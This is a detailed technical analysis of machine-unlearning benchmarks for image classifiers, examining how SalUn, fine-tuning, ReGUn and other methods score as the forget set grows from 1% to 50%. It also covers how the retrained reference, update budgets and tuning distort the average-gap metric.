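SalUn has the smallest gap at every fraction except 40%, where boundary expanding has a slightly smaller one. Only fine-tuning, gradient ascent and $\ell_1$-sparse get steadily worse as the fraction rises from 10% to 50%.

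The methods behave very differently in ways that the gaps don't show. The next table gives the scores themselves for three of the methods, taken from the appendix.

| Method | Score (%) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Forget accuracy | 99.37 | 99.24 | 99.44 | 99.23 | 99.56 |
| | Retain accuracy | 99.88 | 99.89 | 99.83 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| | Test accuracy | 94.06 | 93.97 | 94.22 | 94.27 | 94.23 |
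| | Membership score | 2.70 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 2.15 |
| Boundary shrink | Forget accuracy | 98.22 | 99.38 | 99.37 | 98.82 | 90.24 |
| | Retain accuracy | 98.29 | 99.46 | 99.39 | 98.94 | 90.19 |
| | Test accuracy | 92.69 | 94.20 | 94.15 | 93.01 | 83.71 |
| | Membership score | 8.96 | 1.62 | 2.88 | 13.97 | 32.15 |
| SalUn | Forget accuracy | 97.15 | 96.27 | 93.78 | 93.14 | 92.25 |
| | Retain accuracy | 99.62 | 98.61 | 95.91 | 95.01 | 94.28 |
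| | Test accuracy | 93.93 | 92.75 | 90.72 | 89.76 | 89.29 |
| | Membership score | 14.39 | 13.18 | 14.11 | 15.15 | 16.99 |

### Fine-tuning stands still while the reference moves

Fine-tuning forgets almost nothing whether the forget set is 10% or 50% of the training images, and none of its scores changes by more than about a point across that range. Yet its average gap rises from 3.78 to 6.79, which makes it look as though the method gets worse as the forget set grows.

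To find out where the rise comes from, take fine-tuning's scores at 10% and compare them with the model retrained for 50%:

$$\frac{|99.37-92.09| + |99.88-100| + |94.06-91.72| + |2.70-19.29|}{4} = \frac{7.28+0.12+2.34+16.59}{4} \approx 6.58$$

So a fine-tuned model with unchanged scores would have gone from 3.78 to 6.58. Changing the reference accounts for 2.80 of the 3.01-point rise, or 93%, and the change in the fine-tuned model accounts for the other 0.21. Changing the model first instead gives 0.12 for the model and 2.89 for the reference.

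The other datasets show the same pattern. Fine-tuning's gap grew by 3.01 points on CIFAR-10, 5.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.53 on SVHN, close to the 2.9, 5.8 and 0.5 calculated earlier for a model that doesn't change at all. Fine-tuning's curve therefore essentially shows how the retrained model's performance changes with the size of its training set, measured against a fixed baseline.

The reference's effect is even clearer in Bai and colleagues' results. Their fine-tuned models had a forget accuracy of 99.91% whether 10% or 50% of the images were removed, but the average gap rose from 4.42 to 7.85. Comparing the 10% scores with the 50% reference gives a gap of 7.95, so the change in reference accounts for slightly more than the whole rise.

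Part of fine-tuning's average gap at 50% comes from its higher test accuracy. It scores 94.23% on the test set and the retrained model scores 91.72%, and the average gap counts the 2.51-point difference as an error. SalUn scores 89.29% in the appendix, which is 2.43 points below the retrained model. Test accuracy therefore adds nearly the same amount to both methods' average gaps, even though fine-tuning is almost five points more accurate than SalUn.

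There is an argument for penalizing fine-tuning for its higher test accuracy. A model trained only on the other 25,000 images would be less accurate, so the extra accuracy comes from the images the model was supposed to forget. If a company has lost the right to use those images, it is still benefiting from them. But the test-accuracy term doesn't measure harm to the model, because it penalizes fine-tuning, which did no harm and only failed to unlearn the images.

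The same calculation for the other methods in the main comparison shows how their gaps would have changed if their scores had stayed put.

| Method | Gap at 10% | 10% scores against the 50% reference | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 6.58 | 6.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 6.90 | 7.15 |
| Random relabelling | 7.15 | 4.95 | 6.65 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
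| Boundary expanding | 2.76 | 5.46 | 3.72 |
| Boundary shrink | 2.67 | 4.79 | 8.13 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 2.26 | 3.89 | 5.72 |
| SalUn | 1.13 | 3.68 | 1.92 |

Gradient ascent behaves like fine-tuning. When 50% of the training images are to be forgotten, it still classifies 99.60% of the forgotten images and 99.61% of the retained ones correctly, so it has hardly changed the model. For methods whose scores change a lot, the order of the two steps matters, so the middle column can't be read as a fixed share of the gap. The column is still a useful baseline, and SalUn's gap is well below it because SalUn's scores fell along with the reference's.

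SalUn did not repeat that success in the rerun by Bai and colleagues, where its gap grew from 1.21 at 10% to 3.91 at 50%, and the middle column would have been 4.03. Its forget accuracy fell by only one point, from 97.03% to 96.04%, while the retrained model's fell by three and a half. SalUn's gap at 50% is therefore 1.92, 2.65 or 3.91 depending on the table, although at 10% it is between 1.1 and 1.25 in all of them. The most likely explanation is tuning, which gets harder as the forget set grows.

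### Methods that damage the model

Boundary shrink's gap at 50% is 8.13, not far above gradient ascent's 7.15, but the cause is quite different. Its retain accuracy falls from 98.29% to 90.19% and its test accuracy from 92.69% to 83.71%. The retrained model still classifies every retained image correctly, so the drop in retain accuracy is damage caused by the unlearning method.

Worse, the method doesn't forget selectively. At 50%, forget accuracy is 90.24%, practically the same as retain accuracy. The method lowered forget accuracy by making the model worse at everything, so forget accuracy alone is a misleading measure here, even though it is only 1.85 points from the target, compared with 7.47 for fine-tuning.

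Boundary shrink's run time grows in proportion to the forget set, which suggests that it trains only on the images to be forgotten. At 50% it would then process five times as many of them as at 10%, with no training on retained images to restore accuracy. This can't fully explain the results, since boundary shrink left the model nearly intact at 20% and 30%. Its learning rate came from a search, and a different choice at each fraction could produce jumps like these. The standard deviation of its retain accuracy over ten trials was 2.50 points at 10%, compared with 0.82 at 50%, so some of the runs at 10% probably damaged the model considerably too.

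SalUn has a milder version of the same problem. In the appendix, with 50% of the training images removed, its forget accuracy is 92.25%, almost the same as the retrained model's 92.09%, but its retain accuracy is only 94.28%. It misclassifies about 1,400 of the 25,000 retained images, while the retrained model misclassifies none. The gap between retain and forget accuracy is about two points for SalUn and 7.91 points for the retrained model. In the main comparison, SalUn's retain accuracy is higher, at 97.17%.

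With Swin-T, SalUn's retain accuracy falls from 86.27% at 10% forgetting to 76.25% at 50%, where the model misclassifies almost a quarter of its remaining training data. SalUn still has the smallest average gap of any method at 50%, 7.21, because its membership score is within half a point of the reference. Someone deploying the model might well prefer one that had forgotten less.

### Where the gap shrinks

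Fan and colleagues support their claim that removing 50% of the training images is harder by citing "the increase in the unlearning gap with Retrain for all MU methods". But in the table they refer to, the gap for random relabelling falls from 7.15 to 6.65.

This happens because relabelling overshoots the retrained model. At 10%, its membership score is 37.36%, far above the retrained model's 12.88%. As the forget set grows, the retrained model's score rises to 19.29%, which brings it closer to relabelling's. The same rise widens the gap for a method that forgets too little, such as fine-tuning. Whether a larger forget set seems harder can therefore depend on whether a method scores above or below the retrained model.

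Boundary expanding's average gap rises from 2.76 to 4.82, falls to 2.62 at 40% and rises again to 3.72. The membership score explains the dip, since forget accuracy stays above 99% up to 40%. The membership score climbs from 3.35% at 30% to 15.72% at 40% and 24.87% at 50%, while the reference goes from 14.60% to 18.37% and 19.29%. The average gap shrinks at 40% because the method's score is then close to the reference, as it rises from below it to above it.

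On CIFAR-100, SalUn's own gap shrinks, from 7.54 at 10% to 5.00 at 50%, and nothing about the model justifies calling that progress.

| SalUn on CIFAR-100: distance from the retrained model | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 1.06 | 6.52 |
| Retain accuracy | 2.97 | 5.95 |
| Test accuracy | 6.34 | 5.83 |
| Membership score | 19.79 | 1.68 |
| Average gap | 7.54 | 5.00 |

The average of the three accuracy terms rises from 3.5 to 6.1. The total gap falls only because the membership term improves, with SalUn's score falling from 70.79% to 59.47% as the reference rises from 51.00% to 61.15%. If SalUn's scores had all stayed the same, the change in the reference alone would have reduced the gap to 4.59, lower than the actual 5.00. Plain relabelling and SalUn-soft also get closer to the reference on CIFAR-100, while the six methods that don't use random labels all get further away.

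Some of the numbers in these tables are unreliable. For random relabelling on CIFAR-10, the appendix gives the same four scores at 50% as at 10%, to two decimal places: 92.39% forget accuracy, 99.67% retain accuracy, 92.83% test accuracy and a membership score of 37.36%. Ten new trials with five times as much data to forget would not reproduce all four, so someone must have copied the row. The gap was recalculated against the 50% reference, which gives the 4.95 in the middle column of the table above. The main comparison is the better one to use, and it has different scores at 50%, including a membership score of 41.95%.

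The tables contain other slips. In the SVHN results, influence unlearning and $\ell_1$-sparse have identical scores at 10%, as do gradient ascent and influence unlearning at 30%. Fine-tuning's membership score on SVHN is 2.62% at 10%, 14.44% at 20% and 2.34% at 30%, and the 20% value lowers its average gap to 1.46. In the main comparison, $\ell_1$-sparse misclassifies 1.44% of the forgotten images at 50%, with a standard deviation of 6.33 over ten trials. That is impossible, because ten non-negative numbers with a mean of 1.44 can't have a standard deviation above 4.6. These slips don't affect the comparison of fine-tuning with the moving reference on CIFAR-10, which Bai and colleagues reproduced independently, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a single table cell.

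### How fixed passes tie the number of updates to the forget set

Fan and colleagues gave each method a fixed number of passes over its data. The number of updates to the weights is then

$$U(f) = \frac{E \cdot n(f)}{B}$$

where $E$ is the number of passes, $B$ the batch size and $n(f)$ the number of images in one pass. Fine-tuning passes over the retain set, so $n = (1-f)N$, with $N$ = 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent passes over the forget set, so $n = fN$. SalUn uses both, and $n = N$ throughout.

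With batches of 250 images, for example, going from 10% to 50% forgetting would cut fine-tuning from 1,800 updates to 1,000 and raise gradient ascent from 100 to 500. SalUn would make 2,000 updates at either fraction, but its average batch would go from 25 images with wrong labels and 225 with right ones to 125 of each. Training with half the labels wrong disrupts the model much more, which is probably one reason SalUn's retain accuracy falls.

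The run times follow this arithmetic closely.

| Method | Images processed at 10% | At 50% | Minutes at 10% | At 50% | Speed-up over retraining at 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8,190,000 | 4,550,000 | 43.29 | 23.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 450,000 | 250,000 | 2.37 | 1.31 | 18 | 18 |
| SalUn | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2.66 | 2.68 | 16 | 9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25,000 | 125,000 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 333 | 36 |

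Every row works out at 5.2 to 5.4 minutes per million images. This shows that SalUn trains on the retain set, because if it used only the relabelled images, its run time would grow fivefold between 10% and 50%, as gradient ascent's does. Plain relabelling takes about 2.65 minutes at every fraction, so it must include the retain set as well. The 2.40 minutes that the appendix gives for gradient ascent at 30% is a misprint. Five passes over 15,000 images should take about 0.40 minutes, and the times given for 20% and 40% are 0.26 and 0.53 minutes.

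SalUn's speed-up over retraining drops from about 16 times to 9 as the share of images removed rises from 10% to 50%. SalUn itself is no slower, but retraining is faster because less data is left to train on. With 182 passes for retraining and ten for SalUn, the speed-up is roughly $18.2(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of data removed, and it would reach 1 when about 95% is removed. Fine-tuning remains 18 times faster than retraining because both use only the retain set. Gradient ascent loses most of its speed-up because it processes more data as the forget set grows, while retraining processes less. Bulk deletions therefore weaken the case for approximate unlearning over retraining on time as well as accuracy.

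### Settings that need to change with the fraction

Because the number of updates depends on $f$, a setting that suits a 10% forget set may not suit a 50% one. Fan and colleagues found this when they varied the sparsity of SalUn's mask, the share of weights that stay frozen, in steps of ten percentage points. The model forgot too little when too many weights were frozen and too much when too few were. The best sparsity rose with the size of the forget set. They explain that more forgetting data has a stronger effect on the model, so fewer weights should be updated. Keeping the default sparsity of 50% throughout a sweep would therefore handicap SalUn at some fractions, while retuning it would mean that points on the same curve come from slightly different methods.

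Training settings can affect the results as much as the size of the forget set. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, in almost the same time as in the SalUn paper (2.33 minutes against 2.37). Their model misclassified 6.83% of the forgotten images, compared with 0.63% in the SalUn paper. Their retain accuracy was lower (96.61% against 99.88%), and so was their average gap (2.74 against 3.78). A higher learning rate in their experiment would produce this pattern, since larger steps disturb the model more. In the SalUn paper's separate test of successive deletions, fine-tuning had a forget error of 11.38% after the first 10% step.

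Gradient ascent shows more clearly that very different models can have similar average gaps. At 10%, its average gap was 4.26 for Jia and colleagues and 4.12 for Fan and colleagues. But unlearning went too far in the first model, which lost nearly seven points of retain accuracy and five of test accuracy, and barely changed the second.

In *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, adding random image transformations reduced SalUn's average gap on CIFAR-100 by 40% when the forget set was 10% of the training images and by 19% when it was 50%.

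The published speed-ups leave out the time spent finding good settings. Fan and colleagues searched sparsities from 10% to 90%, which makes nine values in steps of ten points. At 50% forgetting, nine runs of SalUn with a single learning rate take 24.1 minutes, while retraining takes 23.9. Choosing the run with the smallest average gap also requires the retrained model, which makes SalUn unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues propose a way to choose settings without retraining. While training the original model, they estimate how it would score each image if that image had been in the training data and if it had not. When a deletion request arrives, they try each setting for a few steps and keep the one that brings the most images into the expected range.

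## Later image experiments from 1% to 50%, and whether the gap always grows

Fan and colleagues concluded that forgetting 50% of the training images is harder than forgetting 10% for every method they tried. Mirlach and colleagues later ran ten methods at 1%, 10% and 50% on four combinations of network and dataset, and their results don't support this as a general rule. The average gap to the retrained model shrank between 10% and 50% in 28 of 40 cases. Eight of the twelve increases came from two methods that usually leave the model almost unchanged.

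### Ten methods at three fractions

Each result is an average over three random seeds, and all the forget sets are chosen at random. The membership attack is stronger than the one in the SalUn experiments. It divides the model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four reference models trained only on the retain set, so an image no longer looks like training data just because it is easy to classify.

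Mirlach and colleagues' own method, ReGUn, gives the forget set a target based on images the model has never seen. For each batch of forget images, it draws a batch $B_h$ of held-out images with the same number from each class. It then averages the original model's predictions on them:

$$q = \frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{x\in B_h} p_{\theta_o}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The update lowers a weighted sum of two losses, where $w$ is between 0 and 1:

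$$L = (1-w)\,\underset{x\in B_f}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) \;+\; w\,\underset{(x,y)\in B_r}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\big(-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions on the forget batch $B_f$ are from $q$, which is the target for every image in that batch. The second is ordinary training on a retain batch $B_r$. On CIFAR-10, $q$ must be close to a uniform distribution, although the paper distinguishes the two. A random batch of 128 images has about 13 from each class, so a mostly correct classifier's average prediction over it is roughly a tenth for each class. The forget term therefore mainly makes the model less confident, while training on the retain set keeps its answers correct.

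Several of the other methods are new here. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set and does no further training. LUR resets part of the network and then trains it in a way that reduces conflict between forgetting and retaining. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set.

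The table gives the average gap for each method. Outside CIFAR-10, it shows only the change from 10% to 50%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% | 10% | 50% | CIFAR-100, 10% → 50% | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 3.88 | 3.88 | 4.79 | 12.24 → 15.38 | 18.31 → 21.67 | 19.58 → 23.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.82 | 3.82 | 4.80 | 12.11 → 15.31 | 18.32 → 49.44 | 19.58 → 23.61 |
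| SSD | 3.84 | 3.88 | 4.79 | 12.24 → 15.37 | 18.41 → 21.59 | 19.41 → 21.09 |
| NegGrad+ | 3.77 | 3.71 | 2.62 | 11.74 → 5.21 | 13.60 → 5.11 | 9.07 → 4.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.96 → 6.43 | 8.35 → 6.82 | 6.32 → 5.70 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 2.73 | 2.49 | 2.09 | 6.83 → 5.58 | 7.56 → 6.24 | 6.39 → 4.05 |
| LUR | 17.59 | 2.90 | 1.77 | 3.91 → 3.71 | 39.25 → 19.99 | 10.56 → 3.32 |
| SalUn | 1.64 | 2.48 | 2.00 | 6.71 → 5.19 | 10.70 → 6.32 | 7.03 → 5.36 |
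| AMUN | 3.94 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 7.11 → 4.04 | 9.63 → 11.78 | 5.93 → 5.34 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.94 | 2.39 | 2.37 | 8.16 → 7.97 | 6.18 → 14.09 | 6.99 → 6.72 |
| ReGUn | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 4.80 → 3.51 | 4.51 → 5.01 | 3.05 → 1.37 |

SalUn has a smaller gap at both 1% and 50% than at 10% in all four settings. The decrease from 10% to 50% is the reverse of its published CIFAR-10 trend.

### The original model as a baseline

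An unlearning method should at least produce a model closer to the retrained model than the original model is. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent and SSD barely do this at any forget fraction. Their gaps rise at 50% because the retrained model gets worse while their models, like the original, perform about the same.

The original model's reported gap of 3.88 at 1% is almost certainly an error. Its four scores differ from the retrained model's by 0, 5.78, 0.14 and 10.13 points, which average 4.01, and averaging the absolute differences run by run can only give the same number or a larger one. ReGUn's reported gap of 1.21 has the same problem, since its scores imply a gap of at least 1.56. SalUn's scores imply a gap of at least 1.40, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better at 1%.

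The gap that unlearning has to close, between the original and retrained models' predictions, is about the same at 1% and 10% but clearly larger at 50%. Mirlach and colleagues measured it using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and at most 0.69. They report it as ratios, from which one can calculate the divergence on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.036 at 1%, 0.036 at 10% and 0.057 at 50%. For Swin-T on Tiny ImageNet it is about 0.29, 0.30 and 0.37. These figures don't show whether the gap left after unlearning also grows.

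### Why fine-tuning ends up closer

The scores used to calculate the CIFAR-10 gaps show how fine-tuning can improve as the forget set grows. Each cell lists the scores for forget sets of 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.00 / 100.00 / 100.00 | 94.22 / 94.28 / 90.89 | 94.34 / 93.81 / 90.31 | 49.98 / 50.19 / 50.24 |
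| Original | 100.00 / 100.00 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 / 100.00 | 94.20 / 94.29 / 94.17 | 60.11 / 59.50 / 56.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.44 / 97.01 / 95.86 | 94.67 / 93.39 / 90.60 | 90.90 / 90.23 / 88.10 | 54.78 / 53.92 / 52.40 |
| LUR | 74.07 / 96.20 / 96.76 | 73.63 / 94.64 / 91.15 | 72.21 / 90.56 / 88.98 | 50.51 / 54.27 / 52.24 |
| ReGUn | 99.37 / 98.42 / 98.77 | 95.33 / 96.68 / 93.44 | 90.93 / 90.60 / 90.11 | 48.90 / 51.01 / 52.10 |

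Fine-tuning changes the model a lot here, whereas it hardly changed the model in the SalUn experiments. With a 10% forget set, it lowers test accuracy by about four points, to 3.58 points below the retrained model. With a 50% forget set, the retrained model's test accuracy has also fallen, to 90.31%. Error is measured as the difference from the retrained model, so most of the loss from fine-tuning no longer counts.

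Comparing the 10% fine-tuned model with the 50% reference isolates this effect:

$$\frac{|97.01-100| + |93.39-90.89| + |90.23-90.31| + |53.92-50.24|}{4} \approx 2.31$$

The same scores give a gap of 2.80 against the 10% reference. An unchanged model would therefore have appeared to improve by about half a point, slightly more than the 0.40 improvement reported for fine-tuning. For $\ell_1$-sparse, the same substitution reduces the gap from 2.49 to 2.05, close to its reported gap of 2.09 at 50%.

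In the SalUn paper, the fine-tuned model began near or above the reference, so fine-tuning looked worse as the reference fell. Here the fine-tuned model begins below the reference in test accuracy, so the gap narrows as the reference falls. The same happens in the other three settings. As the forget set grows from 10% to 50%, fine-tuning's shortfall in test accuracy drops from 8.79 points to 4.13 on CIFAR-100, from 8.15 to 3.24 with ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and from 8.27 to 2.21 with Swin-T.

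ReGUn's gap to retraining also shrinks as the forget set grows. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays between 90% and 91% at every fraction, which is 3.41 points below the retrained model at 1% and almost equal to it at 50%. The shortfall at 1% would matter to someone who has to honour a small request.

### Forty updates at 1% and 1,760 at 50%

The methods also get much more training when the forget set is larger. Mirlach and colleagues set the length of one unlearning pass by the size of the forget set, even for fine-tuning, which uses no forget images. A ResNet-18 gets ten passes (two for gradient ascent) in batches of 128. On CIFAR-10, ten passes come to 40 updates for 450 forget images, 360 for 4,500 and 1,760 for 22,500.

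In Fan and colleagues' experiments, each fine-tuning pass covered the retain set, so the number of updates fell by almost half as the forget set grew from 10% to 50%. In this paper, the number rises almost fivefold over the same range, so the two sweeps are different experiments.

LUR probably fails at 1% because it resets part of the network, and 40 updates are too few to repair the damage. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74.07% after 40 updates, 96.20% after 360 and 96.76% after 1,760. On Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the damage is worse and the recovery slower, with retain accuracies of 3.94%, 21.50% and 52.18%. Testing LUR at 1% with more updates would settle the matter, but Mirlach and colleagues did not do this. Still, there is no evidence that 450 images are inherently harder to forget than 22,500.

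More training also reduces the compute saved by fine-tuning instead of retraining. On CIFAR-10, retraining processes about 890 times as many images as fine-tuning with a 1% forget set, 80 times as many at 10% and only eight times as many at 50%.

The researchers very probably repeated the search at each fraction, although the appendix gives only one search range per method and network and doesn't say so outright. Their follow-up experiments use one fixed setting for each combination of network, dataset and fraction. In these, ReGUn on CIFAR-10 has a learning rate of 0.005 at 1% and 10% but 0.05 at 50%, and the retain weight $w$ also rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Each point on ReGUn's curve therefore probably shows the best setting found for that fraction, and a single setting would have produced a different curve. Separate tuning helps explain why so many methods stay close to the reference as it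 changes.

SSD is the exception. On ResNet-18, it ran with the settings its inventors recommended, and its scores on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 50% forget sets are practically identical to the original model's. Mirlach and colleagues warn that SSD was not designed for large random forget sets.

Tuning can't help if the search range contains no good setting. Gradient ascent on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 makes about 140 updates at 10% and about 700 at 50%, both with a learning rate of at least 0.001. At 10% the model hardly changes. At 50% its retain accuracy falls to 0.47%, roughly what guessing among 200 classes would give. Its attack score is almost perfect, at 49.93%, because a ruined model reveals nothing about its training data. The average gap reflects this failure, at 49.44 compared with 21.67 for the model without any unlearning.

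Xiao and colleagues, who test at 5%, 10% and 50%, can avoid a fixed budget by stopping once a set share of the images, such as 95%, have scores within the range expected for each image. They use the same ranges to guide their choice of settings. They also report sensitivity to settings as a result in its own right, measured as the difference between a method's best and worst score over all the settings tried. If a method has a small gap but a large difference between its best and worst scores, its results depend heavily on how it was tuned.

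### How the choice of metric bends the curve

The attack's reference models get weaker as the forget set grows, which lowers the attack's score on the unchanged original model. The drop is larger on harder datasets than on CIFAR-10. As the forget set grows from 10% to 50%, the original model's score falls from 73.97% to 67.83% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.40% to 79.74% with Swin-T. The simpler loss attack's score stays at about 75% for the CIFAR-100 model and 95% for Swin-T.

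The weakening attack makes the growth in the original model's gap look smaller. On CIFAR-10, that gap rises by 0.91 points between 10% and 50%, but by 1.57 points when the loss attack is used instead. In the other three settings, the rise in the ordinary gap is only 67% to 73% of the rise with the loss attack. Fine-tuning's gap still shrinks in all four settings with the loss attack, so the weaker reference models don't fully explain its improvement.

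Xiao and colleagues summarize accuracy with a product called the tug-of-war score, which has no membership term:

$$\mathrm{ToW} = \prod_{M\in\{\mathrm{TA},\,\mathrm{RA},\,\mathrm{FA}\}}\left(1-\frac{|M_u - M_r|}{M_r}\right)$$

$M_u$ is the unlearned model's accuracy and $M_r$ is the retrained model's. ToW is 1 when the two match perfectly, so $1-\mathrm{ToW}$ measures how far they are from matching. The next table gives this distance for the mean CIFAR-10 scores above and compares it with the two average gaps.

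| Model | Measure | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Average gap, reference-model attack | 4.01 (reported as 3.88) | 3.88 | 4.79 |
| | Average gap, loss attack | 3.78 | 3.96 | 5.53 |
| | $1-\mathrm{ToW}$, % | 6.3 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Average gap, reference-model attack | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| | Average gap, loss attack | 2.02 | 2.30 | 1.92 |
| | $1-\mathrm{ToW}$, % | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
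| ReGUn | Average gap, reference-model attack | at least 1.56 (reported as 1.21) | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| | Average gap, loss attack | 2.22 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| | $1-\mathrm{ToW}$, % | 5.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

The original model's distance grows by less than a quarter on the usual average gap but more than doubles on the tug-of-war score. At 10%, the original model scores better than both unlearning methods on tug-of-war. This is because the tug-of-war score doesn't count a lower attack score as an improvement, and the accuracy the methods lose outweighs their closer match on the forget set. At 50%, both methods score much better than the original model.

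### Two sweeps with other designs

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* reports a gap that widens quickly as the forget set grows. Its method needs no retain set and works on a linear classifier that takes image features from a pretrained network. With all other settings fixed, the differences from retraining on CIFAR-10 are as follows.

| Difference from the retrained model (points) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
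|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Retain accuracy | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Forget accuracy | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Membership attack | 0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The method moves the weights in a single step,

$$w_u = w^* + H_r^{-1}\nabla_f$$

where $w^*$ is the original classifier, $\nabla_f$ the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $H_r$ the matrix of second derivatives on the retain set. The published version also adds a little noise. For the quadratic loss in the paper's main tests, this step is exact if $H_r$ is known, however many images go. Without the retain set, the method has to estimate $H_r$ by changing the weights at random many times and recording the loss on the forget set. The 14-point gap is thus very likely an error in that estimate rather than a cost of deleting 15% of the data.

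The paper's other tests support the same conclusion. With a 10% forget set, the difference in test accuracy is 15 points with 250 random changes, 2 with 500 and 0 with 1,000. Changing this setting has as large an effect as tripling the forget set. The 10% row of the sweep matches the 500-change row exactly, so the sweep evidently used 500 changes throughout. Nobody has reported whether 1,000 would also close the gap at 15%.

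The researchers say their sweep "perfectly matches" an upper limit they derive for the remaining gradient on the retain set. Ignoring estimation error, that limit is proportional to $n_f^2/(n-n_f)$, where $n_f$ of $n$ images are deleted, so it grows about fourfold when the deleted share rises from 5% to 10% and tenfold from 5% to 15%. The results change in the direction the limit suggests, but the limit applies to a gradient, not to accuracy. It also requires regularization, a penalty on large weights, and the sweep apparently used none, since its 10% row exactly matches the zero-penalty row in a separate test.

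On CIFAR-100, the same researchers replaced the last layers of a ResNet-18 with a linear approximation. The average gap from retraining across the four scores was 1.95 points at 10%, 1.38 at 15% and 1.98 at 20%, with no clear trend. When they used the true $H_r$, the average gap grew from 0.73 to 0.95 to 2.03.

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* varies the forget set from 5% to 40% in steps of five percentage points. Its method, GSUO, lowers the model's confidence on most forget images, pushes borderline ones towards the most similar other class, and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Its main measure is the difference between forget accuracy and test accuracy, which can be computed without a retrained model. The results on CIFAR-10 are uneven.

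| Share forgotten | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Forget/test difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.51 | 82.24 | 81.44 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 99.50 | 82.08 | 82.25 | 0.17 |
| 15% | 99.00 | 81.56 | 81.57 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 98.79 | 81.57 | 82.88 | 1.31 |
| 25% | 98.23 | 81.00 | 84.78 | 3.78 |
| 30% | 98.01 | 80.81 | 81.34 | 0.53 |
| 35% | 98.05 | 80.19 | 82.83 | 2.64 |
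| 40% | 97.65 | 79.92 | 82.62 | 2.70 |

The difference tends to be larger in the second half of the sweep, but it drops from 3.78 to 0.53 between 25% and 30%. The forget set has more than 11,000 images by then, so sampling error can't explain the drop. The table gives no spread over repeated runs. The measure is also small for any model that is equally bad on both sets. For example, LUR at 1% would score 1.42 despite having lost about a quarter of its retain accuracy.

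The paper attributes the decline in GSUO's retain accuracy to the shrinking retain set, saying that even retraining "inevitably" loses accuracy. This is true of test accuracy, but in Mirlach and colleagues' sweep the retrained models' retain accuracy stays between 99.98% and 100% at every fraction. A model that can't fit all its data may behave differently. In the linearized CIFAR-100 experiment, the retrained model's retain accuracy fell from 72% at 10% forgetting to 65.7% at 20%. GSUO's retrained ResNet-18 is between these cases, with 98.61% at 10%. GSUO's sweep has no retrained models at the other fractions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decline is damage from unlearning.

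### Sampling error and random seeds

Forget accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/|D_f|}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy. At $p = 0.94$, this sampling error falls from about 1.1 points at the 1% setting to 0.16 at 50%, where the forget set has 22,500 images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model's forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 points at 50%, about three times what sampling alone would produce. This suggests that differences between training runs matter more when the forget set is large, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

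Forget accuracy is even harder to measure precisely for requests closer in size to real ones. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang et al., 2024) uses ordinary requests of 10 to 100 images. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points for 10 images and 2.4 for 100. With 10 images, each image changes forget accuracy by ten points, which is more than the difference between Mirlach and colleagues' original and retrained models on CIFAR-10. An experimenter would have to pool results from many requests to detect a difference that small.

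Because the average gap uses absolute values, noise also raises it. A second model retrained on the same retain set with a new seed would be a perfect result by definition, but its scores would still differ from the first model's. If the spreads that Mirlach and colleagues report were independent between the two models, the expected gap would be about 0.7 at 1% and 0.4 at 10% and 50%. The true figures are probably lower, since both models would be tested on the same forget images and would tend to misclassify the same unusually hard ones. Even so, a good part of a gap between 1 and 2 at the 1% setting may be noise.

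The same paper reports results for the standard version of ReGUn three times, once in the main comparison and again in two follow-up experiments that supposedly share the same settings. On CIFAR-10, its gaps are 1.21, 1.49 and 1.86 with a 1% forget set; 2.00, 1.99 and 2.12 at 10%; and 1.48, 1.64 and 1.77 at 50%. The spread of 0.65 at 1% is larger than ReGUn's reported lead of 0.43 over SalUn.

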